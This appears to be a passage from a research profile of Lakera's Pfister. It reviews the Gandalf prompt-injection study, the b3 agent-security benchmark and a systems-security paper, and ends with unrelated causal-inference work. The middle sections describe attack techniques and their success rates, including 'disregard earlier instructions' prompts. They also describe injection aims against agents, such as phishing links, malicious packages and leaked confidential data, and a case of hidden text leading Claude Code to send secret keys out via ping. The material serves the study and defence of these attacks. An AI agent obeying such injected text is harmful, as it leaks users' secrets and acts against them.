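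| Weight on users (λ) | Any defence can block | All three must agree | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

When users are given at least as much weight as security, the best rule clearly outperforms both simple ones. The exact gains are uncertain because the user side of the calculation is based on the 60 borderline prompts, and choosing the best of 256 rules on so little data favours rules that did well by chance.

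The third strategy is for the application to end a session after a fixed number of blocked prompts. Attackers often fail several times before they succeed, and some of the failed attempts will have triggered a defence. The team tested this on successful sessions whose final prompt had passed all three C-level defences, running every earlier prompt through the defences as well. With the combined defence and a limit of three blocks, the application would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

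This figure is probably optimistic, because the players faced no such limit and had no reason to avoid suspicious messages. An attacker who knew about the limit could be more careful or start a new session. D-SEC is based on the idea that attackers adapt to a defence, and a replay of old sessions can't capture that.

The effect on users is even harder to estimate, because both sets of legitimate prompts consist of single messages. Pfister and colleagues build artificial sessions of the same lengths as the attackers' and assume that the defence flags each message independently, with the same probability. For a session of ten messages to GPT-4o-mini behind the combined defence, their formula gives a 99.9% chance of avoiding the limit if all messages are ordinary, but only 33% if all are borderline. Real messages are not independent, because someone who works on encryption may trigger the filter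 repeatedly while most other users never do. The limit could therefore shut out a small group of legitimate users almost completely. The team recommends choosing the limit by developer utility. With borderline prompts and λ = 0.4, the best limit is two blocks.

### Which attacks succeed

The appendix uses causal inference to compare attack techniques. Raw success rates would be misleading because players choose different techniques at different levels. A technique that players use mainly against strong defences will seem weak even if it works better than the alternatives.

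Pfister and colleagues therefore estimate how often a technique would succeed if every attacker in a given setting had to use it, whatever the level and model. This is a hypothetical intervention on the choice of technique. They calculate each technique's success rate separately for each combination of level and model, then average these rates using the same weights for every technique. They exclude level D because it had too little data.

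Attacks that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions had an estimated success rate of about 20% against the open-ended chatbot and 50% against the summarisation tool. This is probably because a summarisation tool should treat its input as material to summarise, so an attacker first has to make the model treat it as a command, whereas a chatbot already takes instructions from the user. Indirect questions and requests for stories, poems or partial hints were among the most successful techniques against the two chatbots.

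The adjustment accounts for level and model, but not for player skill. If better players prefer certain techniques, those techniques will appear more effective than they are. The labels are also approximate, since a classifier assigned them after the team labelled 100 to 200 prompts per technique by hand.

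## Agent security, Check Point and his present role

On 16 September 2025, the Israeli security company Check Point announced that it would buy Lakera, which had about 70 employees. Check Point did not disclose the price, but CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* gave an estimate of $300 million. The purchase closed on 22 October (Check Point, 2025). Check Point's annual results list about $190 million in net cash for the purchase (Check Point, 2026), so the press estimate was probably too high, unless Check Point also paid in some other form. CTech reported that Lakera's Zurich headquarters would become Check Point's global research and development centre for AI security.

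In its announcement, Check Point said that Lakera's software had a detection rate above 98% and a false positive rate below 0.5%, but it did not describe the test. If the test used single messages, the detection rate does not show how well the software stops attackers who keep trying, which is the problem the Gandalf study raised.

Pfister's second large study of attacks, *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025), came out in the month the purchase closed. It compares how well different LLMs resist attacks when they run inside AI agents. Pfister is the last and corresponding author. Of the other six authors, four are from Lakera and two, Xander Davies and Alexandra Souly, are from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

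### Agents and threat snapshots

An AI agent is a program that calls an LLM repeatedly and lets it use tools to complete a task. The model it calls at each step is its backbone LLM. The paper's main example is a coding assistant, which works like this:

1. The program gathers the user's request, the relevant files, the team's coding standards and the system prompt into one long text, the context.
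2. The backbone LLM reads the context and returns some code, a request to use a tool (for example, to search the documentation), or both.
3. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the LLM again.
4. When the code is finished, or after a maximum number of steps, the program returns the result to the user.

The LLM has no memory of its own between calls, so everything that can influence its next output is in the context. An attacker who controls even one file in that context may therefore be able to change what the agent does. For the same reason, a researcher can test a single call without building the rest of the agent, which is the idea behind a threat snapshot.

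A threat snapshot describes one moment in an agent's run when someone can attack its LLM. It contains the full context at that moment, the attacker's aim, the place where the attacker's text enters, and a rule that scores the output from 0 to 1. For the coding assistant, the moment is just before it works on some code. The context includes a file of coding rules that an attacker has altered, and the aim is to make the assistant add a malicious software package. The scoring rule checks whether the package appears in the output.

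The benchmark, called b3, uses ten such agents. In four of them the attacker types directly into the chat, and in the other six the attack arrives through material that the agent reads. Five examples show the range:

| Agent | Where the attack enters | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | a website | put a phishing link in the itinerary |
| Investment adviser | an uploaded company report | get a favourable recommendation |
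| Company messaging assistant | the chat | email all staff in the chief executive's name |
| Assistant with a long-term memory | a stored memory | make it talk only about Winnie the Pooh |
| Legal assistant | a court filing | send out confidential witness details |

Earlier benchmarks, such as AgentDojo, simulate whole agents, which takes more work and makes it harder to tell whether a failure comes from the LLM or from the ordinary software around it. Snapshots are simpler, but each covers only one step. Bazinska and colleagues suggest describing longer attacks as chains of snapshots. In their example, one agent writes reports from web pages and a second trades shares based on those reports, so an attacker has to get past both.

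They propose taking the lowest vulnerability score in the chain as a lower bound on the overall risk, because an attacker may also have other routes. For any single chain, though, the lowest score is an upper bound. If two steps each succeed half the time, independently, both succeed only a quarter of the time. The benchmark avoids this problem because it contains only single-step attacks.

### How the benchmark works

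The team needed strong attacks written for these particular agents, so it turned the snapshots into a new version of the Gandalf game. It recruited 947 users and gave each of them one of seven LLMs at random. Players saw a score from 0 to 100 after every attempt and needed more than 75 to advance. The scoring used fixed rules, such as the share of a target text that appeared in the output. A second LLM as judge would have been more flexible, but players might have attacked it.

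The game produced 194,331 unique attacks, of which 10,935 (about 6%) succeeded. The attacks came from 13,920 sessions, or nearly fifteen sessions per recruited user. According to the paper, a new session began when a player cleared the browser's cache or changed device, but that hardly seems enough to explain so many sessions.

Each agent has three levels of defence. The first uses a basic system prompt. The second uses a stricter prompt and, where relevant, adds further harmless material to the context. The third uses the basic prompt but has the same LLM check its own output, and any attack the check catches scores zero. The team resubmitted the successful attacks to all seven models and kept the seven best for each agent at each level, 210 in total. On average these scored 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the attacks in the public dataset.

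A model's vulnerability score is the average of 3,150 attack scores, and lower is better. The team tests 30 combinations of agent and level with 21 attacks each, and runs every attack five times. Many of the scoring rules give partial credit, so the vulnerability score is not quite a success rate. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the attacks succeeded completely or that all of them half succeeded.

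The confidence intervals reflect only the randomness in a model's replies, because they come from resampling the five repetitions while keeping the attacks and snapshots fixed. They do not measure how much the score might change with a different set of attacks.

### What the comparison found

The team tested 34 models, some both with and without reasoning (text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers). Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, ranked first with reasoning and third without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning ranked second. The ranking covers models released up to November 2025, so it does not show which current model is the most secure. Lakera's guide to running the benchmark gives no newer ranking.

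Reasoning made most models more secure, except for two very small ones, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This is the best-supported finding because each model was compared with itself, with only one setting changed.

According to the abstract, size does not correlate with security. Without reasoning, larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and sometimes did worse. With reasoning, the paper's own scores are less clear:

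| Vulnerability score with reasoning | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.28 | 0.31 (mini) | 0.38 (nano) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.36 (Pro) | 0.50 (Flash) | 0.53 (Flash-Lite) |
| Claude 4 | 0.31 (Opus) | – | 0.25 (Sonnet) |
| gpt-oss | 0.44 (120b) | – | 0.45 (20b) |

In the GPT-5 and Gemini families, the larger models were more secure. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge modest gains from size and place them mainly between the smallest models and the next size up. In the Gemini family, however, the big difference is between Flash and Pro. A safer conclusion is that size is a poor guide to security, since a small model ranked first overall.

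Closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, did better than open models, whose weights anyone can download. This does not show that closed models are more secure in themselves, because developers often put extra safeguards around them, while the team tested the open models without any. The best open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 0.34 and beat GPT-5.1 run without reasoning.

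More capable models tended to be more secure, again with exceptions. The two that scored highest on a separate index of agent ability, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only eighth and fourteenth for security. The best and worst models also changed with the type of attack, so for a developer whose agent sends emails, the results for tool use are more relevant than the overall ranking.

### Objections to the benchmark

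The finding on reasoning contradicts what Zou and colleagues concluded from a large public attack competition earlier in 2025. Bazinska and colleagues note the conflict but do not explain it, although Davies worked on both papers. One possible reason is that Bazinska's team kept the attacks that worked best on average across seven models, at least four of which had no reasoning mode. These attacks may be less effective against models that reason, and an attacker who adapted to a reasoning model might do better.

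This is part of a wider problem with fixed attacks, which the paper raises about earlier datasets. The players adapted their attacks to the agents, the defences and whichever of the seven models they faced. The final comparison includes all seven, along with other models that nobody adapted attacks to. A low score therefore shows resistance only to these 210 attacks, and a determined attacker could well find others that work.

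The team replies that the ranking barely depends on which attacks it chose. It tried using three times as many attacks, taking an equal number from each of the seven models, and never testing a model on attacks written against that same model. The last change left the ranking the same. Only weaker attacks made much difference. The team withheld the strongest attacks to prevent misuse, so outsiders who run the public version are using weaker attacks than those behind the published ranking and may get a different result.

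Another check is weak evidence that ten agents are enough to represent the rest, because it probably covered only a few models. The team wrote ten new snapshots and used an LLM to adapt the attacks to them. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original, where 1 means the same order. When the team adapted the attacks back to the original snapshots, the correlation was 0.57. The paper reports that about 97% and 90% of random rankings, respectively, would correlate less well. Those percentages fit a ranking of seven models. With 34 models, a correlation of 0.57 would almost never arise by chance.

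The benchmark also does not measure usefulness. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score of 0, and at the third level nothing penalises a model for blocking legitimate output. Bazinska and colleagues accept this limit, noting that other benchmarks measure ability, and recommend weighing security and ability together, as in D-SEC, the framework from the Gandalf study. This advice is reasonable but difficult to follow with general ability scores, which do not show how often a secure model refuses legitimate users of a particular product.

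### Securing the model or the system

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and other organisations, raises the more basic objection that developers should not rely on the model's resistance at all. It argues that they should treat the LLM as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and that a mechanism outside the model should check every action against a policy before it takes effect. The paper's main reason is that attackers have repeatedly got past defences built into models, first in image recognition and then in LLMs.

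It analyses eleven real attacks on agents. In one, text hidden in a code file led Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to read secret keys and send them out through `ping`, a network command that it could run without asking the user. A more resistant model might have ignored the text, but a rule that kept secret data away from outside servers would have stopped the leak whatever the model did.

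The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bazinska and colleagues write that the backbone LLM is only one part of an agent's security and that the surrounding software is also crucial, for example because it can restrict which actions are possible. Their benchmark can measure how an LLM reacts to a poisoned document, but not how likely the agent is to retrieve that document. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that a robust model reduces the burden on other defences.

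Checks on actions also have limits, as some of the b3 agents show. A policy can stop the legal assistant from emailing a stranger, but it can hardly stop the investment adviser from recommending a bad company, because making recommendations is its job. The model's resistance still matters a great deal for attacks on an agent's judgement. Policies are also hard to write, because an agent's permissions depend on a task that the user describes in ordinary language and may change along the way. The 2026 paper treats this as an open research problem.

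### Security, safety and insecure features

*Breaking Agent Backbones* is also the clearest statement of how Pfister and his co-authors think about the field. They distinguish security, which concerns whether an adversary can exploit an agent in the setting where it is deployed, from broader safety, which also includes problems that need no adversary, such as toxic or unreliable answers. The distinction is not always clear. One of the ten agents is a mental health chatbot that the attacker tries to make swear, and the team puts this test in its own category, "safety".

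They also argue that the weaknesses of LLMs are "better understood as insecure features rather than bugs to be patched". An LLM is useful because it follows instructions in ordinary language, but this also allows it to follow an attacker's instructions. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on the context. For example, a request to add a package to some code is normal if it comes from the programmer but an attack if a stranger hid it in a file. If this is right, no single fix will remove the problem without making the model much less useful, and developers have to manage the risk separately for each application.

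Pfister appears to have made no public statement on wider AI risk or on regulation, in an interview or elsewhere.

### Present role and recent causal research

Pfister still works at Lakera, now part of Check Point, and the revised version of the agent paper lists a Check Point email address for him. His exact title is less certain. His website listed him as a senior research scientist in April 2026, while Lakera's team page listed him in July as a staff research scientist, usually a higher grade. Lakera may have promoted him in between, although its team page is not fully up to date.

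He has continued his causal research alongside the security work. Lazzaretto and colleagues study decisions made repeatedly while conditions change. They split the relation between actions and rewards into a stable part and a changing part, so that a learner needs to relearn only the changing part.

Schur and colleagues study what researchers can learn when no dataset contains both the possible causes and the outcome. One laboratory might record how a set of experiments changes the activity of 100 genes, and another how the same experiments change the growth of different cells. If the experiments affect growth only through those genes, researchers can combine the two datasets to work out each gene's effect. Normally this takes at least as many independent kinds of experiment as there are genes. But if at most three genes have any effect, six kinds can be enough, because two possible answers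 with at most three genes each can differ in the effects of at most six genes.

In their April 2026 paper, Vollmer and colleagues study how to estimate a treatment's effect on an outcome when a hidden factor influences both. Researchers often have an imperfect measurement of such a factor, called a proxy. Adjusting for the proxy as if it were the factor itself generally gives a biased answer. Vollmer and colleagues prove that a single proxy is enough to find the causal effect if researchers know how its errors arise and the proxy retains enough information about the hidden factor.

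In an invented example, doctors tend to give a drug to patients with a severe form of a disease, but the records contain only a test result, not the severity. The test is positive for 80% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, regardless of whether the patient takes the drug or recovers.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Positive tests | 450 | 310 |
| Recovered | 600 | 550 |
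| Recovered, with a positive test | 200 | 97 |

If s is the number of severe cases among the treated, then 0.8s + 0.1(1,000 − s) = 450, so s is 500. The same calculation for the 600 treated patients who recovered shows that 200 of them were severe cases. The recovery rate among treated patients was 40% for severe cases and 80% for mild ones. Among untreated patients, the rates were 20% and 70%. The drug raises the recovery rate by an average of 14 percentage points across all 2,000 patients, 40% of whom were severe cases. A direct comparison of the two groups gives only 5 points, and adjusting for the test result gives about 9.

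The calculation fails if the test is positive equally often for severe and mild cases, because the result carries no information about severity. For factors that vary continuously, the paper sets out a similar condition, called SPICE. The proxy must equal a function of the hidden factor plus independent noise, and different values of the factor must give different values of the function. A proxy that depended only on the square of the factor would not work, since it could not distinguish 2 from −2. The proxy also needs at least as many dimensions as the factor. Finally, the Fourier transform of the noise distribution must have no zeros, so that the noise blurs the information without destroying any of it. Normal noise and many other common kinds meet this requirement, but uniform noise does not. Vollmer and colleagues also provide SPICE-Net, a neural network method for estimating the effect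 from data.

The most demanding assumption is that researchers know the error mechanism. They cannot learn it from the study data alone, because those data do not include the hidden factor. For a laboratory test, they could take the error rates from an earlier study that measured both the test result and the true condition. For a looser proxy, such as income as a measure of living conditions, they would often have to guess, and a wrong guess would bias the estimated effect.
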